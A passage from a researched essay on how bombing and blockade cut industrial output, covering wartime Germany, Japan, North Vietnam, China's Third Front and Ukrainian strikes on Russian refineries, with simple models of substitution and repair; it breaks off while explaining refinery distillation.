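| Ending 19 August 1944 | 900,000 | 100% |
| Last of October 1944 | 700,000 | 78% |
| Ending 23 December 1944 | 550,000 | 61% |
| Ending 3 March 1945 | 214,000 | 24% |

In the railway division that handled most of the Ruhr's coal, the number of coal wagons supplied each day fell from 21,400 at the start of 1944 to 12,000 after the September raids. By January 1945 it was 9,000, and in February almost nothing left the Ruhr. The railway's own coal stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February, so it seized coal on its way to customers, which left factories with even less. By March, locomotives in southern Germany were standing idle for lack of coal.

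Total output held up until November, probably because factories still had stocks of coal and parts. It then fell sharply in nearly every industry. Ruhr steel production dropped by 80 percent between June and December. Some furnaces had been hit, but the main damage was to the electricity, gas, water and transport that the steelworks relied on. On 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks.

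### Oil or railways?

Allied commanders argued about these targets throughout 1944. Spaatz wanted to attack oil, while Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, and his scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman wanted to attack transport. Zuckerman had studied the bombing of railways in Sicily and southern Italy, and concluded that raids on rail centres did the most harm because they destroyed the locomotive repair shops as well as the yards. The results of the campaign in France before the invasion supported his conclusion. Ehlers reports that French rail traffic fell to 30 percent of its January level by D-Day and to 10 percent by early July. In November 1944 Zuckerman's analysts argued that the value of railways as a target was roughly proportional to how much a country depended on them, which was a reason to attack Germany's.

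Many in the RAF opposed an oil campaign until the May raids showed what it could do. Even then, neither side got all the bombers it wanted. For most of the summer of 1944, the heavy bombers mainly supported the armies in France and also had to attack German V-weapon launch sites.

Attacks on oil achieved more per bomb and disabled the German air force sooner. Meilinger puts transport's share of all Allied bombs at 32.1 percent, against 9.3 percent for oil, although many of the transport bombs fell outside Germany. But only the transport campaign stopped production throughout the arms industry, and the Survey called it "the decisive blow" to the German economy. The two campaigns also reinforced each other, as the fuel shortages in Normandy had shown. The commanders' main mistake was probably diverting bombers from both to so many other targets.

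### How much was due to Germany's general defeat?

By the time these campaigns began, Germany was losing on every front, and much of its industry might have failed even without them. The bombing itself caused the damage to the fuel plants, but it was possible because the German air force could no longer protect them. At the loss rates of 1943, the bombers could not have kept returning to the plant at Leuna.

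Germany also lost the Romanian oilfields to Soviet troops in August 1944, but aviation fuel had already fallen by 83 percent by July, and Romania had not been supplying it. Most Romanian and Hungarian oil products went straight to German forces in the east, according to the head of the German fuel producers' association, whose postwar questioning appears in *German Oil Production*. The loss of Romania therefore made things much worse for the eastern armies, but it does not explain the grounded fighters. Allied air forces had also helped reduce Romanian deliveries by bombing the refineries at Ploesti and mining the Danube since the spring.

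The causes of the industrial collapse are harder to separate. Between July and December 1944, monthly steel output in Germany and the occupied countries fell by 1.57 million tons, and the Survey attributed 490,000 tons of this, nearly a third, to lost territory. The wagon figures for March 1945 also cover a smaller territory. The fall in traffic in September and October 1944 is better evidence of the bombing's effect, because the Allies had taken very little German soil by then.

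Tooze argues in *Disintegration* that external shocks alone did not cause the German economy's collapse. In July 1944 one of Speer's planning officials warned that inflation was pushing the economy towards "anarchy", because money was losing its value and firms had less reason to obey the ministry. Inflation probably made German industry less able to cope with the raids. But it works gradually, so it cannot explain why weekly railway loadings fell from 900,000 wagons in one week of August to 700,000 ten weeks later.

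The Survey reported that the full effects of the collapse had not reached the front when the Allies overran it, so what the collapse would have done to the army is unknown. Fuel was the exception, because armies burn it within weeks of its leaving the refinery.

### Japan's shipping

Japan's transport losses came before the heavy bombing. The country imported almost all its oil and all its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and its steelworks relied on foreign iron ore and coking coal. For most of the war, ships were the only part of this economy that American forces could reach.

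Japan began the war with 6 million tons of merchant ships, built or captured another 4.1 million, and lost 8.9 million. The Survey attributed 55 percent of the losses to submarines, 31 percent to aircraft and 9 percent to mines, most of which B-29 bombers had dropped. From April 1945, when the surviving ships kept to short routes and shallow water, mines caused half the losses. Convoys and detours also cut the freight each remaining ship carried by 43 percent in the last months of the war.

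By the middle of 1944, Japan's imports of coal and ore had fallen by two-thirds. Its steelworks could have made 13.6 million tons that year with good materials, but made only 5.9 million. Bauxite imports fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter to 30,000 in the third. By April 1945 no oil was arriving. For a time, Japan protected production of its most important weapons by diverting steel from tanks, lorries and civilian uses, much as Germany had protected explosives production by diverting nitrogen from farming. But by November 1944 even aircraft engine production was falling.

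B-29s based in the Mariana Islands began bombing Japan in November 1944. They dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs before 9 March 1945, when they switched to burning cities at night. Air attacks, including the two atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 civilians and destroyed 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 cities. By July 1945 industrial output was about 40 percent of its 1944 peak.

The Survey estimated that the blockade alone would have reduced war production to between 50 and 60 percent of its peak by August 1945. Its study of factories in 39 cities gives some support to this. In July 1945, bomb-damaged factories were producing 27 percent of their 1944 peak and undamaged ones 54 percent. The average for all of them was 35 percent, about a third lower than if the damaged factories had produced at the same rate as the undamaged ones. The comparison probably overstates the blockade's effect,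 because the raids also kept workers away from undamaged factories and interrupted their supplies.

The bombing often destroyed capacity that Japan could no longer use. It wrecked 83 percent of the country's oil refining capacity after most refineries had run out of oil. The Survey wrote that Japan's economy was "in large measure being destroyed twice over". But output of radar and radio sets fell because the raids had burned down the small Tokyo workshops that made their parts, and the threat of bombing led aircraft engine makers to disperse hastily, which disrupted production.

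The Survey concluded that attacking the railways would have done more than burning cities and factories one by one. Japan had so few ships left that coal from the northern and southern islands had to reach the main industrial areas by train, through tunnels and on rail ferries. The Survey calculated that 650 B-29 sorties carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut the network into five separate zones, and that half as much again each month would have kept it cut. By comparison, the Americans dropped 104,000 tons on cities. Nobody tested the railway plan, and similar calculations about Germany had been badly wrong. But in July 1945 carrier aircraft sank or damaged all twelve ferries that carried coal trains from the northern island of Hokkaido.

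## When does losing factories reduce output?

Destroying a tenth of a country's factories usually cuts its output by less than a tenth, for up to four reasons. Idle plants may take over the work (slack), stocks in depots and in transit may supply users for months, firms may use something else in place of what they lost (substitution), and crews may repair the damage. German ball-bearing makers could draw on all four in 1943, while the German fuel industry had little except repair in 1944.

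### Slack and stocks

People who run an industry tend to underestimate how much spare capacity it has. In 1942 American air force analysts asked railway experts how much rail capacity the United States could lose and still keep its armies deployed. The experts answered that the railways were already strained and that any reduction would be serious. According to *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the analysts decided after further study that the country could lose almost a third without harming the war effort. The experts had been thinking of the railways' existing traffic, much of which the war did not need.

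The analysts put the threshold for Germany at a loss of 31 percent of rail facilities, which was a good guess. German output fell in late 1944, when wagon loadings were 22 to 39 percent below their August level, though stocks had probably delayed the fall.

Much of the slack in a war economy lies in civilian production. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison 2020) describes how the British bombing survey compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 largely untouched ones between April 1943 and June 1944. Output rose in both groups, but the bombed towns ended up 13.7 percent behind the others in total output and only 6 percent behind in war production. The gap in war production also shrank over time, as officials got better at shifting the losses to civilian industry. Like the American study of ten cities, this comparison misses losses passed on to other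 towns, so the true loss may have been larger.

Stocks include the weapons that troops already have. If production stops, an army shrinks only as fast as it loses weapons, and that rate varies enormously. Walt Rostow, an economist who served in the wartime Economic Objectives Unit in London, reproduces the unit's 1943 estimates for Germany, as Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, sets them out:

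| Weapon | In service | Lost per month | Months to lose them all without replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 3 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Submarines | 300 | 6 | 50 |
| Army lorries | 400,000 | 8,000 | 50 |

The unit calculated that if all German bearing production ended, the number of fighters would fall by half after five months and the number of tanks after nine. Combat losses account for only one and a half of the five months. For the other three and a half, bearings and half-finished aircraft already in the pipeline would have kept the assembly lines going. A bearing shortage would have taken years to show in the submarine fleet.

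### Olson's argument

In a 1962 article on how the Allies chose targets for their bomber offensive against Germany, the economist Mancur Olson argued that no industry is essential in itself. Every product has some vital uses and some trivial ones, and a government that loses part of its supply gives up the trivial ones first. It can also move workers and machines from less important work to rebuild what it has lost. According to a VoxEU column, Olson therefore criticised input-output models, which assume that each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Losing any one input is crippling in such a model, but only because the modeller has ruled out substitution.

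Food in Britain is a good test because it seems so essential. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months, but calories eaten per person stayed roughly constant throughout the war. The British ate more bread and potatoes, and farmers grew more.

Olson's claim holds at the margin, where losing a few units of a product does about the same harm whether it is food, steel or bearings. He accepted that losing most of the supply is different, because the cuts then reach vital uses. He thought attacks on supply failed mainly when the economy was rich enough to have many trivial uses to give up and when the attacker interrupted only part of the supply. His example of an attack that reached vital uses was the one on German synthetic oil.

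Substitution also takes time. A designer can replace a ball bearing with a plain bearing, but someone has to redraw the part, retool the machine and test the result. A substitute that takes six months won't help if the war will be decided in three. In *Economic Warfare*, Harrison (2023) replies in effect that the attacker has the same problem, because economic warfare also works slowly, though it is powerful in the end. The outcome often depends on the defender's stocks, which seldom replace a lost industry for good but can keep production going until the substitute is ready.

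### How much substitution is enough?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If an input becomes 1 percent dearer relative to the others and firms then use 0.1 percent less of it relative to the others, σ is 0.1. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, turns this into a loss of output:

Y = [a·E^r + (1 − a)·X^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

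Here Y is output, E is the attacked input and X is all other inputs, each as a fraction of its level before the attack. The letter a is the attacked input's share of total costs before the attack.

Suppose an attack halves the supply of an input that makes up 5 percent of costs. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.1, then r is −9 and output falls to (0.05 × 0.5^(−9) + 0.95)^(−1/9), or 0.695, of its earlier level, a loss of about 30 percent. If producers can't substitute other inputs at all, output falls by 50 percent because the scarcest input limits it. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to E^a × X^(1−a), and output falls by about 3 percent.

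| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 20% of the input goes | If 50% goes | If 80% goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% | 30.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 7.7% |

At an elasticity of 0.1, losing 20 percent of an input has almost no effect on output, as Olson would expect, but losing 80 percent has a large effect. An attacker who saw little effect from the first 20 percent might therefore give up on a target that was worth continuing to attack.

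The best recent evidence on real elasticities comes from natural gas. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated what would happen to Germany if it lost Russian energy. It cites a survey of hundreds of earlier estimates, which puts the elasticity for gas at about 0.18 within a year and 0.68 over longer periods. With these elasticities, halving the input in the example above would reduce output by 15 percent within a year, but by 4 percent over longer periods. But most of the estimates come from ordinary price changes, and nobody knows how well they hold for a sudden loss of half the supply.

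Many Germans feared that less gas would mean less glass, so fewer bottles, so less medicine, and so on until all industry stopped. To test this, Bachmann and colleagues used a model by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that links 30 industries in each of 40 countries through the goods they buy from one another. If buyers along the chain could not substitute at all (elasticities of zero), a 20 percent cut in gas would cut everything that depended on it by 20 percent. With low but positive elasticities, the modeled loss was only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of national spending, because buyers at each stage could switch a little or import the missing product. Simpler and more pessimistic calculations gave losses of up to 2.2 percent of GDP.

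They also derived a shortcut that doesn't require modelling the whole network. It estimates the loss by multiplying the logarithmic fall in the input by the average of the input's shares of spending before and after the shock. A scarce input that nobody can replace becomes very expensive, so its share of spending reflects how severe the bottleneck is. If German gas imports fell by 30 percent and their share of spending quadrupled from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, the loss would be about 1 percent.

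This shortcut gives a reason to doubt the 30 percent loss in the example. At an elasticity of 0.1, halving the input would raise its share of all costs from 5 percent to 96 percent. Firms would presumably find another way to work long before the share rose that high. If it only quadrupled, to 20 percent, the loss would be about 8 percent. That lower estimate assumes firms have time to adjust, so in the first weeks after an attack the loss may be closer to 30 percent.

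Russia cut gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann 2023) found that Germany used about 20 percent less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years, with industry using 26 percent less. Output in the most gas-intensive industries, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20 percent, but total industrial output fell only slightly. GDP shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Studies paid for by a union federation and a business association had predicted a loss of 12 percent. Moll and Schularick were assessing their own forecast, since both had worked on the 2022 study, but the 12 percent forecast could be right only if the German economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent.

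Economies substitute much more than their managers expect. Moll and colleagues suggest a reason for the managers' pessimism other than lobbying. A glass furnace may have no substitute for gas, but a country can close the furnace, import the glass and use its remaining gas elsewhere. The elasticity of substitution is therefore higher for larger parts of an economy.

The German result is nevertheless a weak guide to a country under attack. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas, but consumption fell by only a fifth because Germany bought gas elsewhere. It also imported gas-intensive products such as ammonia. A blockade would cut off much of this trade. The size of the cut also matters. With the 1 percent cost share and the elasticity of 0.05 that Moll and colleagues use as an illustration, losing 20 percent of the gas would reduce output by 2.7 percent, but losing half would reduce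 it by 36 percent. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that such forecasts assume governments leave prices and incentives in place, which many governments have not done.

GDP is also the wrong measure for a war. Explosives are a tiny part of any economy, so a country could lose all its explosives production with little effect on GDP. An arms industry is more like the single furnace than the whole German economy, so its elasticities are probably lower than the gas figures, at least for the first year.

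### The repair race

A country can limit the harm from lost production by using substitutes, and it can shorten the loss by repairing its plants. An attacker who wants to keep output low has to damage plants faster than crews can fix them.

Suppose attacks hit a working plant at an average rate of λ per day, and repairs take τ days. The plant then works for an average of 1/λ days between repairs, so the share of time it spends offline is τ/(1/λ + τ), which simplifies to λτ/(1 + λτ). Across a large industry, this is also the share of plants offline on any given day.

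A hypothetical industry has 100 plants that can each make one unit a day, but it normally makes only 75 units a day. Repairing a plant takes 11 days. If a working plant lasts 21 days on average before the next hit, it spends 11 of every 32 days under repair, so 34 percent of capacity is offline. The other 66 plants run at full capacity, and daily output drops from 75 units to 66, a loss of about 12 percent. Doubling the attack rate puts 51 percent of capacity offline and leaves output about 35 percent below normal.

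| Average days of work before a hit | Capacity offline | Output lost | Damaging hits per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 21% | 0% | 57 |
| 33 | 25% | 0% | 68 |
| 21 | 34% | 12.5% | 94 |
| 10.5 | 51% | 34.9% | 140 |

The first 68 hits a month don't reduce output, because the industry has 25 idle plants that can replace the damaged ones. Each further hit reduces output by 11 units, one for each day of repair. Because output is still steady at 68 hits, an attacker might conclude that the campaign has failed, and the defender might conclude that production is safe, even though the reserve is gone and the next hit would reduce output.

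The last column counts only hits on working plants. An attacker who can't tell which plants are running again will waste many attacks on plants still under repair, and has to send twice as many attacks to get from the third row to the fourth. With good reconnaissance, the attacker needs about 1.5 times as many.

Repair time matters as much as the attack rate, because the formula contains only their product. If repairs took 22 days instead of 11, the attacker would get the 35 percent loss without flying any more missions. The defender gains as much from halving repair time as from shooting down half the attackers. At Leuna, where output averaged 9 percent of capacity, λτ was about 10, so repairs took about ten times as long as the plant then ran before the next attack.

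Substitution adds a second threshold, below which losing an input has little effect on output. If the invented industry makes an input that accounts for 5 percent of the cost of tanks, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.1, the 12 percent loss of the input reduces tank output by only about 1 percent. Doubling the attack rate reduces tank output by more than 12 percent.

The arithmetic rests on several assumptions, and most of them are generous to one side:

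- Repair always takes 11 days. In practice crews and spare parts run short when many plants need them at once, which favours the attacker, while practice and prepared stores of parts favour the defender.
- A second hit on a damaged plant does no further harm, and no hit destroys a plant for good.
- Idle plants can take over at once. That requires workers, materials and transport, and idle capacity of the right kind, since a spare airframe plant can't make engines.
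- The attacker can keep up the same rate indefinitely, and the defender does not build new plants in the meantime.

New investment in German industry more than replaced what the war destroyed. Harrison cites figures showing that the war destroyed about a sixth of the industrial capital in what became West Germany, but that the gross value of this capital was still 20 percent higher in 1945 than in 1936. A third of the capital in place in 1945 was less than five years old.

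### What makes a target a bottleneck

Allied economists understood most of this by early 1943. Rostow writes in *Waging Economic Warfare From London* that his unit looked for the smallest number of targets whose destruction would have the largest, quickest and most lasting effect on the battlefield. An American committee of analysts was asking similar questions about minimum needs, substitutes, stocks and delay. Rostow's unit still recommended ball bearings as a target. Its staff had even cleaned a pile of captured bearings to read their markings, but they knew much more about where the factories were than about what German firms would do without them.

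A target is a bottleneck if it meets five conditions, and failing one badly can be enough to save it:

- Most of the capacity is at a few sites. The number of hits needed to keep an industry down grows in proportion to the number of plants, and so does the number of places the attacker has to watch.
- Nothing can replace it before the war is decided, whether another material, an idle plant, civilian supplies or imports.
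- Repair takes a long time compared with the interval between attacks. A target that crews can fix in days may still be worth attacking, but only for an attacker who can keep coming back.
- Stocks are small, counting both the product itself and the finished goods made from it.
- The armed forces need it immediately. Fuel meets this condition, whereas German shipyards could have stopped work for a year and, at the loss rates of early 1943, left Germany with three-quarters of its submarines.

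## How well do dispersal, burial and duplication protect industry?

A government can try to protect its factories from attack in five main ways. It can split production among many small sites (dispersal), put it underground (burial), build several plants that make the same thing (duplication), shield machines in place with earth, walls or nets (local armour), or move factories beyond the enemy's range.

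| Defence | Protects best against | Cost in efficiency | Time needed | Added dependence on transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Heavy raids on a few known sites | High: more workers, tools and managers | Weeks to months per site | Very high |
| Burial | Bombs that can't reach the chamber | High: damp, cramped, hard to enter | Months to years | Moderate, through a few entrances |
| Duplication | Loss of any one plant | Moderate: some machines stand idle | As long as building the first plant | Low |
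| Local armour | Near misses, splinters, small warheads | Very low | Days to weeks | None |
| Moving out of range | All attacks, until the enemy's range grows | Moderate: suppliers and skilled workers are far away | Months to years | High |

Firms often combine these defences. After British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941, the fighter maker Focke-Wulf moved its production to towns east and southeast of Berlin, beyond the range of bombers based in Britain. A report by the US Strategic Bombing Survey describes four self-contained plants with duplicate facilities, but only the plant at Posen made the firm's tail assemblies. By May 1944 bombers could reach Posen, and they wrecked the plant. Duplication still protected Focke-Wulf, because officials took identical tails from the reserves of two other firms that built the same fighter under licence.

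### Germany's scattered aircraft plants

The German Air Ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole aircraft industry in 1942 and then shelved it. Commanders disliked its defensive character, and industrialists thought it inefficient and costly. The general order to disperse came only with the American raids of February 1944. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Karl Otto Saur, who ran the Fighter Staff, planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones. By the end of the war, firms had moved production into about 300. Engine makers spread their production from 51 plants to 249 between April and August 1944.

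Before a move, firms usually worked extra shifts to stockpile parts, then sent the workers along with the machines. Each new site needed its own jigs, the frames that hold parts in place during assembly, and Germany had too few toolmakers to build them all. Moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen set the Junkers company back three months. Karl Frydag, who chaired the industry's main committee, estimated that dispersal required 20 percent more workers, for jobs such as transport, inspection and chasing late parts.

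The Survey estimated that the industry lost production of 18,000 aircraft, and attributed about half of that to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. That half, 9,000 aircraft, was about an eighth of the industry's estimated potential output. Both the total and the share due to dispersal are rough estimates. The Survey's analysts also thought that the industry would have lost at least as many aircraft if it hadn't dispersed. They were probably right about the spring of 1944, when the raids on aircraft plants were heaviest. This is less certain for the following months, when the bombers had mostly turned to other targets, though large intact plants might have drawn them back.

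Dispersal hid Germany's aircraft industry well. Allied intelligence lost track of many plants and predicted that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but Germany built 77 percent more.

But after dispersal every part had to travel, sometimes several hundred miles, and assembly needs all the parts at once. If a fighter needs parts from ten sites and each shipment has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, all ten will arrive on time in 60 percent of cases. If each shipment's chance falls to 80 percent, that figure drops to 11 percent. Stocks at the assembly plant reduce the delays until they run out. The bombing of the railways in the autumn of 1944 exposed this dependence on transport.

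Japan's hasty dispersal of aircraft engine production went even worse. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the tunnels, railway spurs and power connections were not ready, and that output, which was already falling because of a shortage of special steels, dropped sharply.

### Forests, mines and bunkers

Some German firms hid small wooden factories in forests. At one in Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 workers made wings and other sections of the Messerschmitt 262 jet in 21 green-roofed buildings under the treetops. At the Survey's request, Messerschmitt compared another forest factory, at Gauting, with an underground plant at Kematen.

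| | Forest factory | Underground plant |
|---|---|---|
| Working space | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft (45,000 planned) |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 Reichsmarks | 4,076,000 Reichsmarks |
| Cost per sq ft of working space | 12 Reichsmarks | 151 Reichsmarks |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Fifty hours was about a sixth of a month's work for someone on the industry's 72-hour week, but the forest factory was still a much better choice. The Allies never learned the exact location of any of these factories, although their fighters destroyed many finished jets along the motorway that served as a runway. Germany built only a few such factories, late in the war, so the Allies had little time to find them.

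The engine maker Daimler-Benz moved part of its main plant into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, with room for 2,500 machine tools. Bombs that fell on the hill above did no serious damage inside. But the mine took its electricity from local power stations, and production stopped when bombs hit them. Damp air harmed the machine tools, and cold draughts made the workers ill. In the spring of 1945, air attacks on nearby roads and railways made work impossible. The managers concluded that a buried plant was "a hopeless undertaking" unless it had its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line, as well as underground transport.

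By then the government wanted to bring production back together in concrete bunkers with walls and roofs 20 to 30 feet thick. Two bunkers, each about a million square feet, were half finished when the war ended.

### The Mittelwerk

Germany's best-known underground factory, the Mittelwerk near Nordhausen, assembled V-2 ballistic missiles. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* traces it to a British raid on the rocket research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943. Ten days later the SS brought in 107 concentration camp prisoners to begin turning a set of fuel-storage tunnels into a factory. Thousands more followed. They worked 12-hour days and slept in the tunnels beside the blasting, some without seeing daylight for months. Registered deaths rose from 5 in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944. By April the toll was nearly 6,000, including dying prisoners whom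 the SS had sent to other camps.

Assembly began in late December 1943 but did not reach 600 to 700 missiles a month until September 1944, and the factory never reached its target of 900. That was slow for a project that had started with existing tunnels and unlimited forced labour. But bombing did not stop the factory, and its production lines ran almost until the evacuation in April 1945.

Most of the prisoners never made weapons. In March 1945 the Mittelbau camps held about 40,000 people. Fewer than 6,000 prisoners at the main camp worked in production, along with those at a few small subcamps. Most of the others dug tunnels and built other facilities, almost none of which the SS completed, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *Mittelbau Subcamps*. The historian Jens-Christian Wagner puts the final death toll at over 20,000. That is more than three deaths for every V-2 the factory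 assembled, and about one in three of the prisoners who passed through the camps, a proportion *Mittelbau-Dora Memorial* also estimates.

### North Vietnam's fuel

North Vietnam had no oilfields or refineries, so it imported its fuel, mostly from the Soviet Union by tanker, and stored it in large tanks at a few sites. In 1966 the CIA found that the eleven such sites on American target lists held 95 percent of the country's bulk storage capacity. They looked like an excellent bottleneck to attack, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the fuel system to recover very poorly.

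The strikes began on 29 June 1966. By the end of July they had destroyed 70 percent of the capacity at the large sites but only 7 percent at the known dispersed ones, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. The later figures in the table come from the same volume. The first row comes from the CIA, which may not have counted exactly the same sites.

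| Storage capacity, 1966 | Large sites, tons | Dispersed sites, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June strikes | about 180,000 | about 8,000 |
| End of July | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
| End of December | about 26,000 | 58,000–68,000 |

North Vietnam's total fuel storage capacity seems to have risen between July and December 1966, although the bombing continued. The North Vietnamese had begun to disperse their fuel in the summer of 1965, a year before the strikes, and American newspapers had discussed the plan to bomb it before the strikes began. When bombs wrecked the oil docks at Haiphong, tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges at night. Crews hid the fuel at hundreds of places along the waterways. More of it arrived already in drums. These could not be counted, but CIA's *The Effects of Bombing Petroleum Storage Terminals in North Vietnam* presumes there were many.

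By September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that North Vietnam was not short of fuel. JASON, a group of leading scientists who advised the Pentagon, had concluded in August that the bombing as a whole had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. The trucks that carried supplies south through Laos used less than 5 percent of the country's fuel, so even a severe shortage would not necessarily have stopped them.

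North Vietnam's factories mattered even less. Industry produced about 12 percent of a national income of $1.6 billion, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972). The country made small arms, mortars and grenades in workshops and imported most of its other weapons from the Soviet Union and China. The United States would not bomb either country, so the factories that made those weapons were safe from attack. A second JASON study, in December 1967, found that the two allies had sent about $1.6 billion in aid since the bombing began, more than four times the value of the damage.

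Military commanders blamed political limits on the bombing for giving the enemy time to adapt. This was a fair criticism in the case of the fuel tanks, because the Joint Chiefs had proposed the strikes in November 1965, and a raid then would have hit more of the fuel in one place. But an earlier raid would not have changed how little fuel the trucks needed or where the weapons came from. For the same reasons, North Vietnam is a poor guide to how bombing would affect an industrial country that burns far more fuel and makes its own arms.

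Dispersal and repair required a great deal of labour in North Vietnam. By 1968, about 475,000 to 600,000 civilians were repairing bomb damage. Many had been underemployed farm workers, and an industrial economy with full employment would not have had this spare labour.

### China's Third Front

In 1964, fearing war with the United States or the Soviet Union, China began moving industry inland, building factories, mines and railways in the mountains of the southwest and west. In *The Third Front*, the economist Barry Naughton describes the aim as a huge self-sufficient industrial base that could serve as a reserve if war came. Batson (2020), in *China’s security fears and the Cold War economy*, calculates that the chosen provinces' share of national investment rose from 30 percent or less to around 50 percent during the campaign. Between 1964 and 1980, China spent 205 billion yuan on the region,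 or 39 percent of its investment in basic industry and infrastructure, according to *Third Front (China)*, an encyclopedia article.

Naughton found that Chinese writers of the 1980s acknowledged the programme's huge costs and lasting problems, but only indirectly and through anecdotes. In *The Third Front after sixty years*, he recalls reading a Chinese economist's complaint in 1982 that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the programme. If that figure and the total are comparable, the economist considered about half the money wasted. The mountain sites were far from suppliers and customers, and many needed new railways before they could produce much. Some plants have lasted, and Batson notes that the steelworks at Panzhihua still runs.

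No enemy ever tested the Third Front. That alone doesn't make it a waste, but for a poor country, two-fifths of all investment in basic industry was a very high price. The programme also took so long that much of it would have been unfinished if war had come in the first few years.

### Burying machine tools

In the 1970s, engineers at Boeing, led by T. K. Jones, studied a much cheaper defence against nuclear attack. They packed machines in soft material, covered them with earth and exposed them to large conventional explosions. Machines protected this way could survive a blast that would flatten a factory building. Jones argued that the Soviet Union could use such methods to save its industry and recover from a nuclear war within a few years.

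Critics doubted that saving machines would be enough to save industry. Crews would need warning to bury the machines, which could not produce anything while underground. After an attack, the machines would need power, materials, buildings and workers. An attacker could also respond by aiming closer or using more warheads. If earth cover cuts the radius within which a warhead destroys machines to a third, the area of destruction shrinks to a ninth. That would save many machines scattered around a city, but not those in a plant at the aiming point. American intelligence reported in 1978 that it had seen little sign of the Soviet Union hardening its factories.

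Germany's experience supports the critics. Most of its machine tools survived the bombing without being buried. Simple blast walls could protect the smaller ones, and only a direct hit was likely to damage the largest. Fire did ruin motors and electrical controls. Production still collapsed for lack of coal and transport.

### Precise weapons and satellites

A satellite-guided bomb usually lands within about 10 metres of its aiming point unless the defender jams the signal. Most would hit a 100-foot-square target, which nearly 99 percent of American practice bombs missed in 1941.

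This accuracy weakens dispersal. In 1944 a small workshop could take almost as many bombers to hit as a large plant, because most bombs missed either one. Splitting a plant into ten workshops therefore meant nearly ten times as many raids. With accurate weapons, the number of hits needed depends mainly on how many important machines and buildings there are. Destroying 20 of them takes about 20 hits whether they stand together or apart. Dispersal now protects them mainly by making them hard to find.

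Hiding factories has become harder too. Commercial satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, and radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness. Anyone hiding a factory in a forest would have to conceal its heat, power supply and lorry traffic for years. But workshops in ordinary buildings are still hard to find, because a photograph of a roof seldom reveals what is under it. Ukraine has scattered much of its drone production among such workshops.

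Shallow burial has lost much of its value. In a 1991 test, the American GBU-28 guided bomb went through more than 20 feet of concrete, about the thickness of the thinner parts of Germany's bunker factories. Most weapons still cannot reach deep tunnels, but an attacker can now aim at their entrances, ventilation shafts and power lines. Duplication has kept more of its value, because destroying a second plant still requires a second attack. Iran combined duplication with burial to protect its missile industry. Local armour has become more useful, because many long-range drones carry warheads of only a few tens of kilograms.

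### Plants that have to stay put

Refineries, steelworks and large chemical plants are hard to disperse because, as at the Leuna fuel works, each stage feeds straight into the next. Large plants also cost much less to build per unit of capacity. Engineers estimate that cost rises roughly with capacity to the power of 0.6, so ten plants, each with a tenth of the capacity, would together cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant (10 × 0.1^0.6). A government might accept that cost for new plants in peacetime, but it can't split up a working refinery during a war. Putting a refinery underground would mean enclosing flammable gas and enormous amounts of heat.

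Advanced chip factories need very clean air, stable floors and uninterrupted power, and cost $10 billion or more each. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, so duplicating a factory takes years of machine orders as well as money. Shipyards have to be on deep water, and their docks and cranes are impossible to hide. In 1944 Germany built submarine hulls in sections at inland works, but it still had to join them at the coast. Owners of chip factories and shipyards can put walls around the most important equipment, store spare parts and train repair crews, but otherwise they have to rely on air defence.

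## What have Ukrainian strikes done to Russian oil refining?

Russia has about 35 large oil refineries, which it cannot disperse or bury. Ukraine has attacked them with long-range drones since early 2024. For most of the first two years, the attacks barely reduced the amount of oil Russia refined. But in November 2026, Russian refineries processed about 40 percent less crude than in July 2025. Russia was also importing diesel, although it had been the world's second-largest diesel exporter before it invaded Ukraine.

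### Columns and tanks

A refinery first separates crude oil into parts and then turns those parts into fuels. A furnace heats the crude to about 350°C and feeds it into a tall distillation column, where most of it rises as vapour. The vapour cools as it rises, and its parts condense at different heights. Diesel condenses fairly low, kerosene above it, and naphtha, which refiners make into gasoline, near the top. Secondary units then change these parts chemically. Some raise the octane of the naphtha, others remove sulphur, and crackers break heavy oil into lighter fuels.

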